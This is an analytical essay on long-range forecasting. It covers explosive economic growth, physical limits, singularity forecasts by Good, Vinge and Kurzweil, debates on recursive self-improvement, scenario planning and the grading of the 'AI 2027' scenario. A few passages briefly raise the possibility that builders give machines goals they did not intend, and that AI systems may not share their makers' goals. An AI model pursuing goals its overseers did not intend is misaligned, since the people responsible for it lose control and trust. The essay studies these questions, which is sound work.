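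Anyone can repeat Nordhaus's tests as new figures appear. But his data predate AI systems that write programs and hold conversations. The signs he looked for would also appear only after automation had spread widely, just as the same tests in 1750 would have shown little trace of the industrial revolution.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed about a dozen arguments on both sides. They defined explosive growth as roughly ten times the normal rate in today's richest economies, or 20 to 30% a year. They found that many objections rest on a bottleneck such as energy or land without calculating how much growth it would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that figure because it comes from applying economic models far outside the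 conditions in which they have been tested.

Their criticism of the objections is fair, but it also applies to the supporting case. The loop works in the models because they assume machines that can replace nearly all labour. Ten thousand years of output figures contain almost no information about whether engineers can build such machines within forty years. The long history does, however, provide evidence that growth rates are not fixed. They have risen enormously at least twice, and people who lived just before each change had little reason to expect it.

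### Why even 2% growth has to end

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky argues that even steady growth is impossible over the long run. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than one economy as large as today's. Spreading into space would not help much, since most of the galaxy is more than ten thousand light years away, too far to reach in that time even at the speed of light.

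One possible reply is that economic value exists in people's minds and needs no atoms. A better story can be worth more than a worse one of the same length. But to escape the limit this way, people would have to make life trillions of trillions of times more valuable with the same materials, and it is hard to imagine what that could mean.

The argument shows that growth of a few per cent a year must be a temporary phase, so it is a mistake to treat such growth as normal and require special evidence for any large change. But it gives very little indication of when the phase will end. If the end were equally likely to come at any point in the next 8,200 years, the chance that it would come in the next forty would be about 0.5%. Growth could also end by slowing down, which is as consistent with the limit as an explosion followed by a halt.

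Explosive growth would reach the same limit sooner. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about ten years, so Hanson's next era could last only a short time. Hanson thought growth that fast would very likely meet physical limits within a few decades at most.

Nearer limits matter more for the next forty years. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, 8,700 times as much. Energy use growing by 2% a year would take about 460 years to reach that level. Reaching it within forty years would require growth of about 25% a year, which is about the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. So the supply of sunlight would not prevent explosive growth from starting, or from continuing for several decades.

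Other resources could run short much sooner. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off as before, exhausted the stock, and collapsed almost at once. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, because the people in his model can't change their behaviour as resources run low, as real people would.

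## What did the forecasters of machine superintelligence predict, and how have they fared?

The best-known prediction of a singularity is based on the idea that people will build a machine that designs machines better than they do. This argument doesn't require anything to become infinite, unlike the curves fitted to the history of growth, which reach infinity because of the shape of their equation. Some of the dates given in the prediction have already arrived.

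### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The term "singularity" comes from a tribute to John von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the "ever accelerating progress of technology" seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by becoming infinite.

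Ulam's sentence gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. He was also paraphrasing, so it isn't certain that von Neumann chose the word "singularity". In the same tribute, Ulam describes von Neumann's mixed record as a forecaster. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but afterward he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and none came.

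The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

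Chalmers's *The Singularity* describes the explosion as a series in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Good's definition guarantees only the start of that series. A machine could improve on its human designers' work and then fail to make the next improvement. Thousands of people contribute to a modern AI system, and a machine that surpasses each of them could still achieve less than all of them together. Running many copies would help, but the speed of the explosion would then depend on how many its owners could afford.

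In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected one within a few decades, and his timetable pointed to about 1993 or 1994. Both dates were wrong. Fye's team scored forecasts with a rule that allows an error of 30% of the horizon, but even that would have extended the deadline in Good's 1965 forecast only to about 2011.

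He did much better on the design. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's argument, step by step

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented his version at a symposium sponsored by NASA on 30 and 31 March of that year. He began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear:

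- engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind;
- people become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge treated the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But the first three all depend heavily on better computer hardware, so they are not independent. He also thought enhancing people would very likely be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far, AI has advanced much faster than human enhancement. Chess is a small example. Vinge suggested letting human-computer teams enter tournaments, and Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998. For some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but chess programs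 have improved so much that the human partner now adds little.

Next, Vinge used the trend in hardware to set a date. He needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, and experts disagreed widely about it. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, an American supercomputer maker, a minority thought the largest computers had at least a thousandth of the brain's power. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do much more computing than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the largest computers.

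If computing power doubles every two years, engineers close a thousandfold gap in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 66. The fastest supercomputer of 2022 was about 18 million times as fast as the fastest of 1993. That increase is more than enough to close the thousandfold gap, but about 500 times too small to close the ten-billionfold one.

Because Vinge expected the software to be difficult too, he predicted that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This makes his dates look too confident, because Moravec's range for equalling the brain ran to 2032, later than the latest date Vinge gave for surpassing it.

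The third step is feedback. Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, including the creation of still more intelligent minds in less time. He compared this with the rise of humans, who can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test designs through the survival and death of animals. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. He thought the decisive change might take a month or two, or even a day or two.

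Finally, Vinge claimed that forecasting fails beyond this point, which he called a singularity, because our models of the world no longer apply. He later explained that he had borrowed the physics term for a place where a simple model breaks down, and that he did not think anything would become infinite.

### Within thirty years, or by 2030?

Vinge's essay contains two forecasts with different deadlines. The abstract states that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and that the human era will end shortly afterward. Counted from the symposium, the thirty years ended in March 2023. In the text, Vinge mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

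The case for calling the 2023 forecast wrong is that nobody could build a superhuman intelligence in March 2023, when the thirty years ended. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and its time horizon on METR's tests was only a few minutes. More than three years later, people still run governments, companies and laboratories.

A defender can reply that Vinge predicted only the "means". By 2023 engineers had computers that far exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and the basic methods for training large neural networks. If somebody reaches superhuman intelligence in 2028 by scaling up those methods, the means arguably existed by 2023.

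This defence is weak because the text of the essay predicts the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, not only the means to create it. The defence would also let almost any forecaster claim success later, since most inventions use methods that existed some years before. On a plain reading, the 2023 forecast failed. It could still count as close if greater-than-human intelligence arrives by early 2032, because Fye's rule allows an error of nine years on a thirty-year forecast.

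Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 could still come true. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, though few people expected otherwise. If METR's trend continues, AI will be able to complete month-long tasks in 2027 or early 2028, which leaves some time for further progress before the end of 2030. But in most of the surveys described earlier, the chance of human-level AI does not reach 50% until after 2030, and Vinge was predicting something beyond human level.

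It is hard to tell how confident Vinge was, since "I'll be surprised" might mean a 10% chance of being wrong, or 30%. In September 1998, during the email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a very sudden takeoff first among the possible outcomes and "no Singularity" second, because engineers might never learn to manage very complex software. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his work, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He died in March 2024, a year after his first deadline.

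People may still disagree in 2031 about whether Vinge was right, because two of his routes to superhuman intelligence are so loosely defined. Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 discussion that companies were already superhuman intelligences, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. By that standard the event happened well before 2005, and Vinge predicted it too late. A fairer test would also require the rapid acceleration that he said would follow.

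### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions scored only 7% in Luu's review, relied even more on hardware. According to Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil used exponential trends in several technologies to predict a singularity before mid-century. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that a computer would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would occur in 2045.

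The 2029 forecast is unusually easy to check. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Under the bet's rules, each judge has two hours with each candidate.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported results from a shorter version of the test. Judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This result makes Kurzweil look much more likely to win the bet than he did in 2002, but the bet allows judges two hours, which gives them far more chances to find a weakness. Winning the bet also wouldn't prove that a machine matches human intelligence in general. Kurzweil assumed that only a machine with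 the full range of human abilities could pass, but language models can converse very convincingly while still failing at other things people do.

Nobody can grade the 2045 forecast yet, but the calculation behind it is easy to check. Kurzweil put the human brain at 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing. A year's spending would therefore buy:

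(10^12 ÷ 10^3) × 10^26 = 10^35 calculations a second

That is a billion times the total for all human brains, which is why he chose 2045.

Hardware is far behind this schedule. In 2025, $1,000 spent on a graphics processor bought at most about 10^15 calculations a second, and only at the very low precision that some AI programs can use. Reaching 10^26 by 2045 would require a 10^11-fold improvement in twenty years, or a doubling every six and a half months. At a more realistic doubling every two years, $1,000 would buy about 10^18 in 2045, a hundred-millionth of the predicted amount.

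Kurzweil's date could still be right. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same hardware, and a machine might not need 10^35 calculations a second to transform the world. But if a singularity came in 2045 without the hardware he expected, his success would owe a lot to luck.

### A study of AI predictions, and its error

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied Platt's complaint about moving deadlines. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Critics of AI forecasts often cite this result, because a date that is always about twenty years away is close enough to excite people but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon.

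Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that predictions by experts looked just like those by non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that their published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, it found that people working specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

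The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the misread column, but it is weaker evidence than critics suggest. People who expect human-level AI in two hundred years have little reason to publish a date, so a collection of published dates will contain too many near ones. Good and Vinge don't fit the pattern well either, since the latest dates they gave were 35 and 37 years ahead.

In AI Impacts' recent surveys, the date by which respondents give machines an even chance of doing every task has also moved 19 years earlier in about eight years, rather than being pushed back. But the latest answers still put it about 18 years ahead, which is where failed predictions used to cluster.

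### Does each improvement speed up the next?

Everyone who predicts a sudden singularity relies on the feedback in Vinge's third step. The most careful early criticism of that feedback appeared in 1998, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

In his own comment, Hanson described an engineer whose only job is to make itself 1% smarter, again and again. If the job never gets harder, each improvement takes less time than the one before, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. The table shows what happens for different rates at which improvements get harder, assuming the first takes a month.

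| Each improvement makes the next one | First doubling of intelligence takes | Second doubling takes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | Infinite after 8.4 years |
| 1% harder | 5.8 years | 5.8 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 2% harder | 8.4 years | 16.7 years | Ever slower growth |

One more percentage point of difficulty turns an explosion into ordinary exponential growth, and another turns that growth into a slowdown. Nobody in 1998 could measure the difficulty that accurately. Hanson pointed out that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, which suggests that chips got harder to design about as fast as engineers got better at designing them.

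The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument applies best to physical industries. A mind that improves only software has fewer people to wait for, though it still needs computer time for its experiments.

The two sides sometimes disagreed less than they seemed to. The programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers would eventually provide nearly all of the world's thinking power. Hanson replied that this might make the economy double every two years, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Yet that is growth of about 41% a year, well above the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Someone planning for the next forty years would have to prepare for enormous change under either view.

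By 2026 AI companies could measure some of this feedback directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though human staff still supervised the work. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These findings need independent confirmation because Anthropic produced the figures itself and used its own models to rate the work.

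The rise to 26% is consistent with the pace of progress not having doubled. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of its former time, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. This calculation is crude, because AI can also help with work it doesn't lead, and people may use the time they save to attempt harder projects. But it shows why a rapidly growing share could have a modest effect at first and a large one later.

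Cunningham and others, also writing in September 2026, found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion. Other researchers expect that to change soon. That month, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers that mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Some prominent researchers doubt that today's methods can get that far. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes claims that the newest ones are AGI. If they are right, AI will automate the easier parts of research and then stall, as in the bottom row of the table. Even if LeCun is right, a different kind of AI could start an intelligence explosion later, so his claim is an objection to early dates more than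 to Good's argument.

The evidence so far supports the claim that AI can do a growing part of the work of improving AI, but not yet that this makes each improvement come faster than the last. The most useful measure to watch is the pace of improvement as AI's share of the work grows.

### Can anyone see past a singularity?

Vinge stated his claim about unpredictability more strongly in some places than in others. His essay describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable".

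Taken literally, this contradicts the rest of his argument, because the claim that the human era will end is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the singularity. The closing pages of *The Coming Technological Singularity* go further and describe minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at very high speed.

Vinge had compared humans after the singularity to goldfish, which can't understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, but people can, so someone could explain to them at least the general nature of a more capable mind. Finney made a similar point about butterflies. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but its habit of flying away from large animals serves as a good enough forecast of human behaviour for its purposes.

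The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for limits that would apply to any intelligence. Relativity gives strong reasons to think nothing can send signals faster than light, and quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. He also pointed out that a forecast can be useful without being certain. A future is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another.

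Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. He thought people could predict a good deal from the goals that builders give their machines. Such predictions depend on builders giving machines the goals they intend, and he accepted that builders might make a serious mistake.

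In reply, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He made a milder claim instead, that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to that. But he complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions on how soon and how fast the change would come and would not defend them. He thought Drexler had done the same with nanotechnology.

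The strong claim fails, but the milder one still matters for a forty-year forecast. Nielsen's limits are reliable, but they rule out very little that people care about. The speed of light, for example, doesn't help predict who will have a job in 2066. Forecasts about jobs, politics and families rely on data about how people behave, and those data become less useful if other kinds of mind make many of the decisions.

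Vinge preferred to compare possible futures and ask what early signs would distinguish them. In the future without a singularity, he imagined that the usefulness of software would rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in hardware, such as a doubling every two years, would then produce only linear progress in what computers could do. The sign of this future would be programmers still writing large systems by hand, with one painful failure after another.

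Vinge expected one sign of an approaching singularity to be a shift to less predictable methods that resemble biology. He wrote in 1998 that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon adopted the approach throughout AI. They now train such networks on examples and often can't explain in detail how the result works. This prediction was much better than his thirty-year deadline, though the success of neural networks doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will follow. His second sign, lasting unemployment across the economy as machines take over even skilled work, has not appeared.

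## How are scenarios built, and what are they good for?

Vinge compares possible futures and asks what early signs would distinguish them, which is close to what planners call scenario planning. Planners write several accounts of the future, usually without claiming that any one will come true, and use them to test decisions they have to make now.

### Kahn's imaginary wars

Herman Kahn took up scenarios at RAND because nobody had fought a war with hydrogen bombs. With no past cases to study, he used invented wars as artificial case histories. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he described a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation. An analyst might start with a crisis in Berlin, follow it into a war, and mark each point where a leader could have chosen differently.

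Kahn thought the detail in a scenario was valuable in itself. Writing an hour-by-hour account of a nuclear war forces the writer to consider who would have the authority to end it, a question that can be skipped in an abstract discussion. He also hoped that scenarios would weaken "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the distant future will resemble the present. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits him with convincing the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end in very different ways, some much better than others.

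Critics complained that Kahn's scenarios had lost touch with reality. He replied that he did not use them to predict, and that nobody can be sure a story about the future is unrealistic before that future happens. For the same reason, Millett writes, Kahn saw no use for probabilities in his scenarios. He valued plausibility but warned against keeping only the most likely stories, because many events in history would have seemed implausible beforehand.

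This reply makes it hard to say what would count as a bad scenario. Kahn also made outright predictions, including the hundred innovations he listed with Wiener, so readers had some reason to mistake his scenarios for predictions.

### Shell and the oil shock

The best-known use of scenarios in business began at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed business would continue as usual. Pierre Wack, then a planner at its French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach instead. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how his team started with two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market to foreign companies. Combining two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. The exercise disappointed Wack because it produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with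 one another.

Wack decided that planners first had to separate what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had not yet arrived. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood within days.

Wack's team then looked for the equivalent in the oil market. They asked what they would do in each producing country's place. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Meanwhile, demand for imported oil was rising in America, Europe and Japan. By 1973 the planners were certain that prices would rise steeply, though they didn't know when or by how much.

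Shell's executives had built their careers on expansion, and many did not want to hear this. So Wack's team wrote a scenario in which nothing much changed, called it the "three miracles", and showed them what it would require. Companies would have to find enormous new reserves everywhere at once, producing countries would have to use up their oil to suit their customers, and no war or accident could ever interrupt supplies. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil in each region at 30%. If exploration had to succeed in five regions, and the outcomes were independent, the chance would be 0.3^5, or about one in 400.

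Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. The 1972 scenarios by Wack's team had placed the disruption in 1975. An earlier Shell study had expected Gulf producers to dominate the energy market for perhaps 10 to 15 years. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, about twelve years after the embargo.

How much this helped Shell is less clear. Rejeski and Olson write that the company diversified its supplies before the embargo, but Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats a report that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios caused the rise. One company without a comparison group can't show how much scenarios helped, and much of the story comes from Wack, who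 led the work.

Shell's famous success with scenarios was largely a correct prediction of the direction of oil prices, based on a careful study of what producers wanted. The prediction covered only a few years, though, and Harvard Business Review (2013) argues that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future.

### Four futures for 2066

Many planners now use a procedure much like the one in Wack's French experiment, with his later ideas added. Suppose a government wants to plan care for frail old people in 2066.

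1. It chooses a question connected to a real decision. Here the question is how many carers to train and how many care homes to build.
2. It separates what is nearly fixed from what is uncertain. Everyone who will be over 80 in 2066 is already about 40 or older, so planners can estimate how many people might reach that age. They can't know how healthy those people will be, or how much of the work machines will do.
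3. It crosses the two most important uncertainties to make a grid.
4. It writes a short account of each future and gives it a memorable name. Wack later regretted presenting six scenarios in 1972 without proper names.
5. It chooses signposts, which are observable events that would show which future is unfolding.

| | People become frail at the same age as now | People become frail ten years later |
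|---|---|---|
| **Machines give little physical help** | *Short of hands:* care takes a large share of all workers, and wages for carers soar | *Long retirement:* homes stand half empty, but pensions cost far more |
| **Machines wash, lift and dress people** | *Robot wards:* a few technicians run large homes, and loneliness is the main complaint | *Staying put:* most people live at home until their last months |

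A signpost for the bottom row might be a machine on sale by 2040 that can get a person out of bed and wash them in an ordinary home without a helper. For the right-hand column, it might be a three-year rise by 2040 in the average age at which people first need daily help. The dates and numbers matter because without them people can argue afterwards about whether the sign appeared.

The grid has weaknesses. Rapid progress in AI might improve both robots and medicine, which would make *Staying put* and *Short of hands* more likely than the other two scenarios. Planners who picked different uncertainties, such as immigration and war, would get four different futures. The real 2066 will probably fall between the corners or outside the grid.

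### Dator's four types, and working backwards

All four futures in the grid also assume a prosperous country with a working government. Jim Dator, who thought useful ideas about the future should appear ridiculous, had a way to catch this kind of omission. He sorted the stories people tell about the future into four types and asked groups to work through one of each:

- In **continued growth**, the economy keeps expanding, and the country pays for more carers and homes.
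- In **collapse**, the economy or the state breaks down, and families look after old people with no outside help.
- In **discipline**, people accept strict limits for the sake of a shared value or a scarce resource. Every young adult might owe two years of care work.
- In **transformation**, technology or a new way of life changes what it means to be human. Medicine might end frailty, so that nobody needs the homes.

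Without guidance, groups can easily write four scenarios that are all versions of continued growth. Dator's four types prevent this, but they don't show how likely each one is. Taking all four equally seriously is a rule for discussion and isn't evidence that collapse has a 25% chance.

Backcasting starts from an end state and works back to the present. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes an early version, in which analysts choose a future to reach or avoid, such as a world government, and ask what sequence of events might lead to it.

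Suppose a country wants to burn no gas for electricity in 2066. If a gas power station runs for thirty years, the last one should open by 2036, or its owners will have to close it early. Whatever supplies power in a windless winter week must therefore be ready to order by about 2036, and engineers would need to be testing it well before then. Working backwards in this way connects the 2066 goal to research budgets now, but it shows only what would have to happen. A step that looks nearly impossible is a good reason to doubt the goal.

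### Why a detailed story persuades

Detail makes a scenario useful, but also makes it seem more likely than it is. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) called this the conjunction rule and showed that people often break it.

One experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy* used 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the likelihood of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion of Poland is only one of the ways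 relations could have broken down.

Each analyst in this experiment saw only one statement, so nobody contradicted themselves. The second group's statement also gave them a cause for the breakdown that the first group might not have considered, so the first group's estimate may have been too low. But the two averages can't both be right. A story can remind people of a real danger and still lead them to overestimate the probability of the story as a whole.

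Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole, so the problem is worst in long stories such as Gordon and Helmer's scenario for 1984. Even if each of ten independent steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. *Burdensome Details* advises asking where each added detail came from and what supports it. For instance, if a story about an arms race names China as the other side, the writer needs a reason for choosing China. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make a result seem too unlikely when there are many possible routes to it, but a single scenario describes only one of them.

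### Can an unlikely story improve a plan?

An unlikely scenario can still expose a weak plan. Hospital planners who imagine a flood may notice that their generator is in the basement. The exact flood they imagine will almost certainly never happen, but many other floods would ruin the same generator.

Planners who use scenarios still need probabilities, because they can imagine more dangers than they can afford to guard against. If a hospital can move its generator for $1 million, and losing it in a flood would cost $200 million, the move is worth the money when the chance of such a flood is above 0.5%. The hospital can decide without a precise figure, as long as it knows whether the chance is clearly above or below 0.5%.

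Few researchers have tested scenario exercises under controlled conditions, and the results are mixed. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), transport planners came to prefer more flexible investments, but their confidence in particular investments did not consistently rise or fall.

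One drawback of scenarios is that they can inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described asking experts on Canada to work through scenarios in which Quebec left the country or stayed. The experts then raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the total for a complete set of alternatives came to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the most flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters. It is therefore worth checking that the probabilities still add up to 100% after a scenario exercise.

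These experiments measured people's judgments soon after the exercise. They don't show whether organisations that use scenarios make better decisions over decades, which is the question that matters most here.

### The Long Boom

Scenarios with dates can be checked more directly. In July 1997 the technology magazine *Wired* published "The Long Boom", in which the futurist Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, and the journalist Peter Leyden described 25 years of peace and prosperity. In their story, open markets and new technology spread wealth everywhere, Russia has the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, and people reach Mars by 2020. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, a later book version claimed that growth of 4 to 6% a year was sustainable. The American economy grew by about 2% a year over the next two decades.

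A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short. They included a new Cold War between China and the United States, a Russia that is run by a mafia or threatens Europe, a halt to European integration, a climate crisis that disrupts food supplies, an uncontrollable plague, and a cultural backlash against progress. The list resurfaces online so often that the fact-checking site Snopes confirmed it was genuine. In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, Kottke counts seven of the ten as having happened.

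That count is generous. Schwartz and Leyden's plague would kill more than 200 million people, while estimates of deaths from the coronavirus pandemic run to tens of millions at most. European integration suffered when Britain left, but the European Union still grew from 15 members in 1997 to 27. The warning about Russia holds up much better. Other warnings, such as the backlash that "stops progress dead in its tracks", are worded so loosely that a reader could judge them true or false in almost any decade.

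The main story is just as hard to judge. Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, calls it a "smug neoliberal fantasy". In The Technium's *The Bigger, Better Boom*, a former co-editor of *Wired* argues that the boom did arrive in the sense that living standards rose for most people in the world, although many of the expected inventions did not appear. Schwartz still believed in the long boom in 2022, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022).

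Leyden later wrote that all ten dangers had appeared in some form without stopping the larger story. Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, objects that people who adjust old predictions until they were right will never learn anything from them. The objection is strong, because Schwartz and Leyden had presented the ten items as things that could end the boom. If all ten can happen while the boom continues, a reader in 2010 could not have used them to judge whether the scenario was on course. To make them usable as signposts, Schwartz and Leyden would have had to set thresholds and say beforehand what they would conclude if the world crossed them.

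Karpf also calls this kind of scenario a prediction with built-in deniability. That criticism of "The Long Boom" is fair, because the article gave no probability for its scenario and told only one hopeful story, whereas Shell's planners would have written several.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project has been much more willing to compare its forecasts with what happens. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group included many numbers so that people could check them.

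In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with reality. It expressed most results as a pace, so a measure that moved half as far as predicted in the time available had a pace of 50%. The overall pace was about 65%.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
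| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The story puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, those 32 months become about 49 (32 ÷ 0.65), which moves it to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, which moved the end of the story to mid-2030.

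The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them concern computing power. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete is growing at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group first published, which contained an error. The programming test on which progress was slow was also a poor measure. OpenAI audited some of its hardest problems and reported in February 2026 that more than half had faulty tests that rejected correct answers.

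By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. This moves the end of the story to between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the programming test that had gone so badly, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from that change. It judged the part of the story about mid-2026 to be more of a miss. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and American companies' security was probably weaker than in the story.

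The pace also depends on estimates that the group revises. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed to a score of 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research. The reply was that the score was so low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the speed-up, and much less because the speed-up was growing slowly.

One reader told Lifland and Kokotajlo that they could grade the story's predictions about revenue and test scores, but not its claims about whether AI systems share their makers' goals. Another doubted that success at separate programming tasks shows when AI could take over software engineering.

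A deeper problem is that the method assumes the world is following the story's path at a different speed. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, so a good score that year barely tests the story's most important claim, that automated research then sets off a rapid acceleration. Similarly, ten years of data can't distinguish an exponential curve from a logistic one. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to say with high confidence whether the acceleration will begin in 2027.

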